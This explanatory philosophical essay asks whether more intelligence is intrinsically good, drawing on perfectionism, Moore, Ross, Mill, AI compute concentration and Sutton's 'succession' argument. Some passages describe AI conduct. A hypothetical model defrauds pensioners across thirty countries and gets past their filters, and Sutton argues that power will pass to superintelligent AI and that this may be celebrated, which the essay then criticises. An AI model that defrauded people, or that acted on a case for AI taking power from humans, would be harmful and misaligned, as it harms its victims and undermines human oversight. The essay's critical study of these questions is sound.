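# Is More Intelligence in the World Good in Itself? The Claim and What It Assumes About Control and Distribution

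## What the claim says

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company founders and economists believe that the world is better the more intelligence it contains. Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. For most of history, the only ways to get more of it were to raise more people or educate them better, and AI adds another. In a January 2024 open letter, *The World Needs More Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng framed the debate over AI as one basic question: "Are we better off with more, or less, intelligence in the world?"

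Ng argued that we are much better off with more intelligence. After a year of public warnings that AI might escape human control or even cause human extinction, he suggested asking anyone with such worries whether they want more intelligence in the world. Most people would probably say yes, but they could mean that intelligence is good in itself, good for its results, or good as long as certain conditions hold. People who say yes can still disagree about whether to build more capable machines or who should own them.

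### Kinds of value

People usually explain why something is good by pointing to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping a person in need. Helping is good because it meets the person's needs, and meeting those needs is good, perhaps, because it brings pleasure. If someone then asks why pleasure is good, the only answer left may be that it just is. Whatever comes last in such a series of explanations has intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth having apart from anything it leads to.

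An aspirin has instrumental value because it stops a headache, and nobody wants the tablet for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such things add no value of their own to the world, since all their worth comes from what they bring about. If there were an easier way to get the same relief, nobody would lose anything by skipping the tablet. Likewise, if the value of intelligence were purely instrumental, a world that reached the same health and happiness with less of it would be no worse.

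Pleasure is the clearest example of conditional value. Friends laughing at a joke and a bully laughing at a crying child may enjoy themselves equally, but many people would call only the friends' enjoyment good. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) discusses a similar view, that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person has it. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such goodness intrinsic. Under a strict test, a thing is intrinsically good only if a universe containing nothing else would be good, which rules out value that depends on a relation to something else. A looser usage counts such value as intrinsic. Hurka thinks the choice matters little, because any claim made in one vocabulary can also be made in the other.

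People can value something both for its own sake and for its usefulness. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives the example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake, but only because it is also a useful pan. Someone could value intelligence in the same way, for its own sake but only if it is of some use.

The British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining it in complete isolation. This test helps separate the answers to Ng's question. Suppose a universe contained only one brilliant mind that never made, helped or harmed anything. A person who thinks intelligence is good in itself has to say that this universe contains something good. A person who values intelligence only for its results would find nothing to value there. A person who thinks intelligence is good only under certain conditions would first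 want to know more about the mind, such as what it is trying to do.

Different evidence also bears on each answer. Proof that AI had left a country poorer and unhappier would count heavily against the view that intelligence is good for its results, but it would not refute the view that intelligence is good in itself, because something can be good in itself and still do harm on balance. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, attributes much of the confusion in debates about AI to treating such questions as one, and adds the question of survival value, or whether a trait helps a species to last. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years.

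Ng's letter is mostly about the results of greater intelligence. He credits much of civilisation's progress to people becoming smarter and better educated. He also mentions, as "nuances", how to share the wealth that AI creates, how AI will affect jobs and how to keep AI from evil uses. A reader who thinks the value of intelligence is conditional would treat these nuances as conditions for more intelligence being good.

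### What "intelligence" means

No definition of intelligence is widely accepted. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six candidates, including test scores, solving complex problems, maximising rewards and accurate prediction. He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a definition of such a word can be more or less satisfactory for a purpose but never simply right or wrong. Carnap found that people who argued about probability often meant two different things by it, the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run frequency of an event. People who argue about Ng's question may likewise have three different meanings in mind.

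Psychologists often use "intelligence" to mean the mental ability that tests measure. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the modern tests to Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and some psychologists take the general ability behind that pattern to be intelligence itself. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what the tests test". Critics find this circular. They also object, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports, that correlated scores could have causes other than a single underlying ability.

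Researchers have applied the same approach to machines. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They test for ten abilities, taken from a leading psychological model of human cognition, and give each a tenth of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's results still show how uneven an AI's abilities can be. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, so a different weighting would have changed its total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that although the psychological model was developed independently of AI, researchers use their own judgment when they adapt and weight its tests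 for machines, and should disclose those choices.

A second meaning, common in computer science, is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter arrived at it by collecting psychologists' definitions and looking for what they shared, and then turned it into a formal measure. Their definition allows any goal. Robert Sternberg, one of those psychologists, mentions people who want good grades and people who want to become basketball players or actresses. But someone who achieves his goals in many environments is highly intelligent in this sense whether he wants to cure a disease or steal from other people's bank accounts. Legg and Hutter allow that a mind with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract way, but they consider such intelligence unobservable and of no practical consequence. Moore's lonely universe is therefore hard to use with their definition, because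 intelligence in their sense shows only in interactions with an environment.

Ng defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge "to make good decisions". A good decision here seems to be one that serves the decider's own aims, whatever they are, because in the next sentence Ng grants that intelligence can serve "nefarious purposes". On that reading, his definition is close to Legg and Hutter's and does not imply that intelligence benefits people. If a good decision had to turn out well for everyone it affects, a brilliant fraud would not count as a display of intelligence. The claim that more intelligence improves the world would then be close to true by definition, since more intelligence would mean a greater ability to make decisions that benefit people.

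Ng is not alone in this. Binet described intelligence as judgement, "otherwise called good sense". In ordinary speech the word is a compliment, and *Making Intelligence* (2022) treats it as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another, since calling someone healthy describes the state of their body and also approves of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI also describe and evaluate, because each involves a choice about which abilities are worth having. Klotz goes further and treats "intelligent" as a judgement on how a system copes with a particular situation, so on this view nobody can settle the value of intelligence in the abstract. Even if Klotz is wrong, "more intelligence" already sounds like praise, and the risk is that a listener will agree to it before anyone has said what there will be more of.

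### The parts of the claim

"More intelligence" could mean more knowledge, more ability or faster learning. Legg and Hutter doubt that a library is intelligent, though it holds a great deal of knowledge. They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more now, but the child learns new things quickly, and Legg and Hutter favor learning speed. With machines, the phrase could also mean one system that reasons better than any before it, a million copies of an ordinary one, or the same system in the hands of more people.

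Some measures of intelligence count only what earns money. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as machines that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed with Michael Bhaskar a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite both as definitions that contain value judgments. Skill at looking after a sick parent at home would hardly count on such a measure.

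To say that the world has more intelligence than before is to compare totals, which requires a way to add up the intelligence of different minds. The economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *An aggregate Bayesian approach to more (artificial) intelligence?* (2023) explicitly considers intelligence in "aggregative terms", alongside energy, land, people and capital. Hectares of land and joules of energy can be added, but IQ points can't, because an IQ score describes a person's performance relative to a group. Test-makers set the group's average at 100, so if everybody became sharper by the same amount, the average on a freshly adjusted test would still be 100. Even a reliable ranking of minds would not provide a total, just as arm-wrestling contests can rank people by strength without producing quantities to add.

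Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought a person's awareness of something beautiful was very valuable, although the awareness alone and the unseen object each have little or no value. If he was right, then even if we could total the world's intelligence, the world's value might not rise in proportion to that total.

The phrase "in the world" does not specify who holds the intelligence. Ng writes about the cost of hiring a skilled doctor or a patient tutor, and hopes that AI will make intelligence cheap for everyone, which is a hope about access. A patient who consults a doctor uses the doctor's intelligence without acquiring it, and the doctor can still raise the fee or move away. Owning a system, controlling what it does and being allowed to use it are separate things, and the total amount of intelligence does not show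 any of them. That total would be the same whether a billion people each had a share or one company had all of it and rented it out.

Calling intelligence good leaves open whom it is good for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain named John. Good health is good for John, but one can admit this and still deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. Greater intelligence likewise benefits a swindler but harms his victims. Ng speaks of what is good for us "as a society" and Cowen of what is good or bad for humanity, but a society or humanity as a whole can gain while some people in it suffer serious losses. Others would count the machines themselves, if machines can have interests, or would ask whether the universe as a whole is better, regardless of anyone's interests.

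Anyone who judges intelligence by its effects also needs a rule for mixed effects. Some philosophers would call a thing with good and bad effects both instrumentally good and instrumentally bad. Others call it instrumentally good only if its effects are good on balance. A third group also wants to count what it prevents.

### The position in late 2026

These questions have become pressing because machines are quickly adding to the world's capacity to solve problems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in November in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the group's index of AI capabilities. The total computing capacity of the chips that train and run such models has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.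 The capacity sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a slower pace than the surge of 2023, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. More computing power lets companies train larger models and run more copies of them, though it is not the same as intelligence.

A few companies and countries control most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China together control 90% of global computing power.

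The companies that own the chips and the companies that build the leading models only partly overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic are at the front of model development, but neither controls its own chips, data centres or cloud platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, together used somewhat less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

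Capable systems are also available outside the large companies. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, which Bogaart and colleagues also describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each.

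## The case that intelligence is good in itself

The most developed argument that intelligence is worth having apart from its uses comes from perfectionism, the view that developing certain capacities, or achieving certain excellences, is good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys it. Hurka (2021), in the encyclopedia article *Perfectionism*, counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Marx, Nietzsche and Moore among the view's defenders. His list of the goods they have named includes knowledge, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and the achievement of difficult goals, but not intelligence itself. A perfectionist case for intelligence therefore has to argue from the value of knowledge or achievement.

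### Aristotle on contemplation

Aristotle looked for the good life by asking what human beings characteristically do. He thought that just as a good flautist plays the flute well, a good human life consists in doing the characteristic human thing well. He ruled out growth, which plants share, and perception, which animals share, and concluded that the characteristic human thing is activity in accordance with reason.

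In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranked contemplation above all other activities. He meant thinking about truths one already knows more than searching for new ones. He argued that people can keep up contemplation for longer than any physical activity, and that a wise person can do it alone, whereas a just person needs other people to treat justly. He also thought that the intellect was the best thing in us, and that people love contemplation for its own sake because it produces nothing further, while politics and war always aim at some other end.

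That last reason is close to the modern idea of intrinsic value, but it doesn't fit well with most enthusiasm for AI. Aristotle most valued thinking that produces nothing, while people who want more AI usually want it to produce something, such as a cure or a cheaper tutor.

### Hurka's account of rationality

Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is the best-known modern version of the argument. Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), shows how it gets from human nature to the value of knowledge. The argument starts from the principle that developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature is good. Hurka takes the central capacities to be those that a human being could not lack and still be human. He counts only essential properties that humans have as living things, which rules out trivial ones such as being identical to oneself. His list includes theoretical rationality,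 the capacity to form beliefs on evidence, and practical rationality, the capacity to form and carry out intentions. He holds that exercising theoretical rationality well means knowing a lot, which he understands as having many true and justified beliefs that connect with one another in complex ways.

Some knowledge is worth more than other knowledge. Hurka measures the difference by how far a belief extends across space, time and objects, and by how many other beliefs it organises, regardless of subject matter. The belief that a certain pier was wet at noon last Tuesday and the belief that the moon's gravity raises the tides may be equally true and well justified, but the first concerns one place at one moment, while the second concerns every ocean over billions of years. Someone who knows about the moon can also explain why high water comes later each day, why the highest tides follow a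 full or new moon and, perhaps, why the pier was wet. A hundred unconnected facts about the pier would not explain as much. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher of Moore's generation, also thought general principles worth more than isolated facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*.

Hurka treats intentions in the same way. A woman who spends twenty years building up a school has thousands of smaller aims, from hiring a cook to passing an inspection, that all serve one large aim. This gives her life a unity that a series of unrelated errands lacks. Difficult games also score well on this measure. Trapping the king on a chessboard is a trivial goal, but a good player pursues it through layers of plans.

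The perfectionist case is strongest here. A mind that learns and reasons better can hold beliefs that cover more and are better organized, and can carry out longer and more complex plans. Hurka's measures have no cap at the human level, so a mind that understood how physics, biology and economics fit together would have more of this good than any person has ever had, even if it took no pleasure in that understanding and nobody else benefited.

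The perfectionist can also deny that intelligence is merely a tool for getting knowledge. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, gives the example of understanding a car engine, which takes more than true beliefs about pistons and carburettors. A person who understands the engine can also work out what would have happened if the choke had opened fully. This ability to draw inferences is part of understanding, not just a cause of it, so intelligence in use would share in the value of understanding.

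### Moore's test and Ross's two worlds

Moore's isolation test is less encouraging. To apply it, we ask whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely alone. Moore used the test in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), to guard against the mistake of supposing that whatever we cannot do without must be good in itself. This mistake is easier to make about intelligence than about most things, because there would be no medicine or music without it.

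Moore thought that the greatest goods were personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. Knowledge was part of both, but he described it as "having little or no value by itself". To show what it contributes, he imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that don't exist. The illusion is permanent, so the person is never disappointed. Moore still judged this universe much worse than one in which the scenery and company were real, partly because the person's beliefs were false. True belief can therefore add a great deal to the value of a whole, even if it would be worth nothing alone.

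The same reasoning limits what intelligence can contribute. Moore held that being aware of beautiful qualities has little or no value without the appropriate emotion. On this view, a listener who could trace every harmonic relation in Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but felt nothing would have almost none of the good that music offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he may later have valued knowledge more highly, since his *Ethics* (1912) mentions it several times as a possible good alongside pleasure. But he never saw intrinsic value in achievement or any other way of changing the world. If he was right, being good at getting things done would give an intelligence no intrinsic value.

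A perfectionist could complain that the test is unfair to knowledge. Whether a belief is true depends on something outside the believer, so taking away everything except the believer takes away most of what there is to know. The complaint is reasonable, but we can meet it by isolating a mind together with the things it knows. Suppose one mind has worked out the laws of its own small universe, and another, alone in a similar universe, could work them out in a moment but has never had a thought. The only thing to admire in the second universe is what its mind would do if it ever started thinking. If either universe contains something good in itself, the first is the better candidate, because its mind understands something.

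In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross instead compared two worlds with the same amounts of virtue and pleasure, where pleasure goes to the virtuous to the same degree in both. People in one world understand far more about the nature and laws of the universe. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this world was better. Many readers will agree, and since the two worlds are equal in pleasure and virtue, they cannot be preferring it for either of those.

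But Ross varied understanding, not intelligence. Suppose that two worlds have equal understanding, and that people in one are more intelligent while people in the other have patient teachers and long schooling. It is much harder to be sure that the more intelligent world is better. Or suppose that the more intelligent people know less because they have used their intelligence for court intrigue. Ross's reasoning then favours the other world. His comparison is therefore very little evidence that intelligence matters, though it is good evidence that understanding does.

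Ross's own ranking of goods was also less favourable to the intellect than his thought experiment suggests. He held that virtue was infinitely better than knowledge, and that knowledge, considered merely as a condition of the intellect, was no better than pleasure. As a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he ranked a piece of knowledge above a pleasure only if it at least partly fulfilled a desire to know, because he counted that desire as a virtue. If a mind held a complete theory of physics but had never cared about the truth, its knowledge would not rank above pleasure. In a later book Ross replaced knowledge on his list with "intellectual and aesthetic activities", which brought him closer to Aristotle's view that the good lies in doing something.

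### A capacity and its exercise

Aristotle distinguished having a capacity from using it. He observed that a person could have every virtue and yet be asleep or do nothing for a whole lifetime, and hardly anyone would call that a good life. At the Olympic Games, the crown goes to a competitor even if a spectator is stronger. Intelligence is also a capacity, so if the value lies in understanding or achieving something, unused intelligence has no value in itself.

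A data centre that holds a very capable AI model but is switched off has, in one sense, all of its capacity. The chips and the trained parameters are in place, and the system could solve hard problems as soon as somebody restored the power. A perfectionist who values the exercise of intelligence has to say that it adds nothing yet. People do admire a pianist on her day off, which might suggest that a developed capacity is already an excellence, but part of what they admire is the playing she has done, and they expect her to play again. If the model never runs again, it is hard to see how keeping it makes the world better.

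Now suppose the data centre is switched on and produces spam. If it sends the same advertisement for pills ten million times, it works hard, but it only repeats one simple plan with little understanding of anything, so a perfectionist can easily give it a low score. A cleverer fraud is harder to score low. The model might spend months persuading pensioners in thirty countries to hand over their bank details, finding their addresses, getting past their filters and adjusting its tone to suit each of them. This plan extends across space and time and organises many smaller aims under a larger one, so it does well on Hurka's measures, which don't depend on what a plan is for.

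A defender of Hurka can reply that the fraud wrecks its victims' plans and gives them false beliefs, so a perfectionist who cares about everybody's development can condemn it on balance. That is a good reason to shut the machine down, but it still leaves a little intrinsic value in the swindle. Some people will accept this, since they already admire the planning of a bank robbery while hoping that the robbers go to prison. Kauppinen avoids that result by holding that practical reason aims at competently achieving ends that are worthwhile and fit together, so even a perfectly executed fraud is a failure of practical reason. But this makes the value of using intelligence depend on what it is used for. Kant took a similar view of all the talents of the mind.

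Even using a capacity well does not guarantee success. Von Kriegstein points out that a person can reason faultlessly from misleading evidence and end up with a false belief. She has exercised her rationality as fully as someone with better luck, but she lacks knowledge. He concludes that a theory like Hurka's, if based only on the exercise of capacities, gives value to skilful thinking and justified belief but no particular value to knowledge. The same goes for achievement. In 1908 a newspaper in Dayton, Ohio, praised the Wright brothers for their grit, their persistence and above all their "quality of compelling success". Equally gritty and persistent inventors whose aeroplanes crashed would have exercised the same capacities.

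The perfectionist can accept that success adds no value. This option best suits someone defending intelligence itself, because any intelligence at work would then be good to the extent that it worked skilfully. But a data centre that reasoned brilliantly from corrupted measurements to a false theory of physics would be as valuable as one that found the true theory, and most people think it matters whether the Wrights' aeroplane flew. The philosopher George Sher, whom Kauppinen follows here, accordingly places the value in the successful exercise of a capacity, measured by whether it reaches its goal. His version fits ordinary judgments better, but it makes the value depend partly on evidence and luck, which intelligence cannot fully control.

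### Perfectionism beyond the human species

Hurka's argument begins with human nature, so as it stands it gives no reason to value reasoning in a machine. Dale Dorsey argues in *Prudential Perfectionism* (2024) that the argument should not begin with the species at all. He imagines that Neanderthals survived and came to live among us as neighbours and friends, with the same intellect and command of language as ours. If a person's good consists in developing the nature of their species, what is good for a Neanderthal would differ fundamentally from what is good for their human neighbours. Dorsey finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Aristotle would have had some sympathy with Dorsey, since he thought that the gods contemplate too.

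One could replace "human being" with "rational being", and a machine that reasons might then qualify. Dorsey regards this as an improvement but asks why rationality should be the category that counts, since a person may also be a biped, an omnivore and a baseball fan. He prefers the category of "valuer", a being that cares about things and can do so coherently and appropriately. A valuer flourishes when the things it rightly values come about. This theory could cover non-human minds, but it gives the intellect no special place. It implies that learning physics is not in itself good for a man who loves his garden and has no interest in physics.

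It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to flourish. The general perfectionist formula is that a thing's good is to flourish as the kind of thing it is. Dorsey is unsure how to apply this even to his cat, which might count as a predator, a domestic animal or a creature that can feel pleasure. The choice of kind is even more open for a machine. Classed as a spam generator, for example, a system would flourish by sending more spam. Kauppinen looks instead to the capacities that define who someone is. In adult humans these include feeling as well as reason, so a system that reasoned but felt nothing would be a doubtful case.

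A defender of machine intelligence would do better with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) calls nonhumanistic perfectionism. Some people believe that great works of art and science have value beyond what they do for human lives. If so, a deep theory of nature might make the world better whoever or whatever discovered it, and nobody would have to decide whether the discoverer had a welfare. Whether the discoverer must be conscious is a separate question. But this version gives up Hurka's explanation of why knowledge is good, so its defenders need another account of why science counts as a good in itself and stamp collecting does not.

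It also moves the value from the thinker to the thing achieved. A simple program might prove a theorem by checking millions of cases, and a brilliant mind might prove it by insight. If only the result matters, the extra intelligence has added nothing. One could reply that how somebody reaches a result also matters. Gwen Bradford, another perfectionist, ties the value of an achievement to good planning and intense effort, and von Kriegstein agrees that, other things equal, an achievement is worth more if it took more of both. But greater intelligence usually makes a given task easier. On this view, a very capable machine that proved the theorem easily would have achieved less than a student who struggled to prove it, and it could make up the difference only by taking on harder problems.

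### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill argued for the intellect from a different starting point. He was a hedonist, meaning that he thought only pleasure was good in itself. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick shared this view, but most philosophers who have written about intrinsic value reject it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill claimed that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He held that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it and would not give it up for any quantity of the other.

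Mill wrote that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied with his lot. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

Mill's judges may favour intelligence because they are intelligent themselves. Anyone who qualifies as a judge has spent years developing the tastes being judged and may be proud of them. Mill thought that people who know the higher pleasures but drift away from them have lost the capacity to enjoy them, which easily dies from neglect. Perhaps some have, but if everyone who comes to prefer the lower pleasures is disqualified for this reason, the judges cannot decide against Mill. It is also doubtful that Socrates knows what the lower pleasures are like for a fool. He has eaten, drunk and dozed in the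 sun, but always as Socrates, and the fool may enjoy these things more.

In Mill's defence, experience often comes with bias, and we do not usually dismiss the experience for that reason. People who have listened to a lot of music are partial to it, but they are still better judges of a string quartet than people who have never heard one. A judge's bias is a reason to look for other evidence, though it does not show that the judge is wrong. Mill offered little other evidence. He did not conduct a survey, and his claim about what intelligent people would refuse is his own impression of them.

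Even if the judges are right, their verdict is only about pleasures. It would support the value of enjoying poetry or mathematics, which requires someone to enjoy them. It would give no reason to value problem-solving that nobody, including the solver, enjoys.

### Why developing one's nature should be good

The perfectionist still has to defend the argument's starting principle. Bernard Williams observed that humans are distinctive in many ways that have nothing to do with a good life, such as lighting fires and having sex without regard to season. Hurka responds by counting only essential properties, but the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that modern biology has no place for a human essence. Evolution does not preserve a fixed set of traits that every member of a species must have.

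Dorsey raises a different objection, which would hold even if humans had an essence. If scientists established that lighting fires was essential to being human and reasoning was not, we would keep our opinion of the good life and lose interest in the essence, rather than conclude that arsonists live well and scholars waste their time. This suggests that people decide what is valuable first and then choose a theory of human nature to match. Sher recognised the risk of circular reasoning here, in which an activity is valuable because it uses a fundamental capacity, and the capacity is fundamental because using it is valuable.

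Moore had made a related point against philosophers who held that all good things are good because they realise the true self. In *The Ideal*, he asks whether "realising the true self" would have any value if it could exist alone. He thought that if something that realises the self is good, it cannot be good solely because it realises the self. If understanding the tides is good, the understanding itself may be enough to explain why, without any mention of human nature.

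Perfectionists have some replies. Hurka spends the first part of his book defending the ideal directly, so his case doesn't rest only on the attractive list of goods that his theory produces, and a reader who finds the ideal compelling can accept a few odd results. The theory also explains why a good life for a person differs so much from a good life for a cat, which a bare list of goods does not. Kauppinen drops the appeal to biology and starts from the aims built into reasoning. Anybody who reasons about a question is trying to get it right and to see how the answer fits with everything else, so understanding is success by a standard that the reasoner has already adopted. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that meeting the standard makes a life better. A person who gives up on a crossword halfway also fails by a standard they had adopted, but they don't obviously live any worse.

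Hedonists think the search is unnecessary. Sidgwick argued that a world without consciousness, and in particular without pleasure, would contain nothing good, and concluded that pleasure is the only ultimate good. Moore replied that this does not follow, because even if nothing is good without some pleasure, other things may add value once pleasure is present. Hedonists can also try to explain away the appeal of Ross's better-informed world. Ignorance is dangerous in ordinary life and knowledge is useful, so people could prefer knowledge out of habit even when Ross tells them to hold happiness equal. Moore himself agreed that most knowledge matters chiefly as a means. But this explanation works less well for his eternal dreamer, whose false beliefs will never harm him. Kauppinen describes children whom a cult keeps in ignorance. The guru may be kind, and the children may grow up happy and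 even do worthwhile things by accident. Most people would still say that the children's lives lack something important, which a hedonist has to deny.

Other philosophers hold that what is good for people is getting what they want or value. This theory easily handles a case that is difficult for perfectionists, which Dorsey borrows from P. G. Wodehouse. Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. This is good for him, though he exercises none of the capacities philosophers usually mention. On a desire-based theory, understanding is good in itself only for people who want it. That seems right about Bertie but wrong about the cult's children, whose upbringing may have taught them not to want understanding. A desire theorist can appeal to what the children would want if they were free and well informed, but some of them might not want to understand the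 world even then.

### Understanding and achievement among other goods

Hurka later gave up pure perfectionism. By 2001, von Kriegstein notes, he still counted knowledge and achievement as perfectionist goods but accepted pleasure as a good of another kind. In a 2020 work that Kauppinen discusses, Hurka describes knowledge and achievement as two forms of a single value, a rational connection to reality, in which the mind matches the world when someone knows something and the world comes to match the mind when someone achieves a goal. Kauppinen asks how this connection benefits the person if a lucky guess would have got them the same thing. That is a fair question about welfare, but someone who thinks the connection is simply good, and not good for anyone in particular, does not need to answer it.

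This more modest claim is the most defensible part of the case. It fits the examples of Ross's two worlds, the eternal dreamer, and the Wright brothers, and it does not require a human essence. It also gives intelligence a real role, because intelligence makes the connection rational instead of lucky. But the value is in the connection, so an idle mind has none of it, and a mind that reasons its way to falsehoods has at most a little.

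The claim also leaves open how much understanding is worth compared with other goods. Hurka's later list includes friendship, virtue and pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, friendship and understanding may not be comparable enough to rank a life rich in one against a life rich in the other. A person who accepts the modest claim can say that discovering a new law of nature makes the world better in one respect, even if nobody profits from it. To say that the world had become better overall, they would also need to know how other goods, such as friendship and pleasure, had changed.

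## The case from the point of view of the universe

Perfectionists usually begin with human nature, which makes it hard for them to explain why a machine's reasoning would be good. Some technologists begin with the history of the universe instead. Matter formed stars and planets, at least one planet produced life, and life produced minds. These technologists welcome more intelligent minds as the next stage, whether those minds are human or machine.

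The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) to explain impartiality. From that point of view, he thought, one individual's good matters no more than any other's. Sidgwick was talking about individuals, whose lives can go well or badly, while the technologists often mean the development of the universe as a whole. It is less obvious why anyone should care about that.

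### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable, meaning that power and resources will pass from humans to artificial minds or to humans heavily augmented by AI.

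His argument has four steps. First, no government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how to run it. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level and build superintelligence, an artificial mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

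The argument includes the first step because a single world government could decide to keep AI below the human level. Without one, a country that holds back cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same. But the United States and China control most of the world's computing power, so an agreement between the two governments might delay succession for a long time. The fourth step is also open to doubt, since many very intelligent people have no power.

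All four steps are predictions, so someone could accept every one and still dread the result. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton presented the same four in a keynote that month as realistic forecasting, and he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly.

Sutton looks forward to it for two reasons. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he thinks discovering how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also asks us to set aside our human point of view and consider the universe, whose history he divides into four great stages. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities.

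The last transition matters to Sutton because designing differs from replicating. Humans, animals and plants are replicators. They make more of themselves without understanding how the new ones work. Two parents can produce a clever daughter though neither knows how a brain thinks. Someone who did understand intelligence could change it in more ways and at different speeds, and the new minds could design others in turn. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this. He described making machines that design new things as part of humanity's role in the universe in a keynote in Edmonton, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

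Current AI models do not fit the fourth stage well. Developers train them on huge amounts of data and only partly understand how the resulting systems work. A trained model is also easy to copy. Sutton considers today's large language models a dead end, so he could argue that they are not yet the designed minds he means. But in the same interview he wondered whether an AI with extra computing power should improve itself or send a copy to learn something on the other side of the planet, which suggests that the age of design may still involve a great deal of replication.

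Patel accepted the four steps but was less comfortable with the pride. Sutton had said that we can choose whether to celebrate the new minds as our offspring or be horrified by them. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over nation states or atom bombs, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Patel has the stronger argument. A bad present makes change more attractive, but many possible changes would make things worse.

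Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to control it. He also said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable succession would happen to many people who never agreed to it.

### More, Kurzweil, effective accelerationism and Musk

Technologists had held similar views for decades. In the 1990s the philosopher Max More led the Extropy Institute, which aimed to overcome human limits through technology. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, and his first principle was "Boundless Expansion". In a new version, More (1998) called humanity a transitory stage in the evolution of intelligence.

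The new version also had limits, which its cosmic language might obscure. More wrote that Extropians favour technology for its beneficial results, not for its own sake. He had also renamed the first principle "Perpetual Progress". More (2000) explained on the movement's mailing list that the old name had sounded to many people like growth for growth's sake, with a "pave over the universe" image. Intelligence was only one item in his definition of extropy, and he wanted more of it mainly to improve lives.

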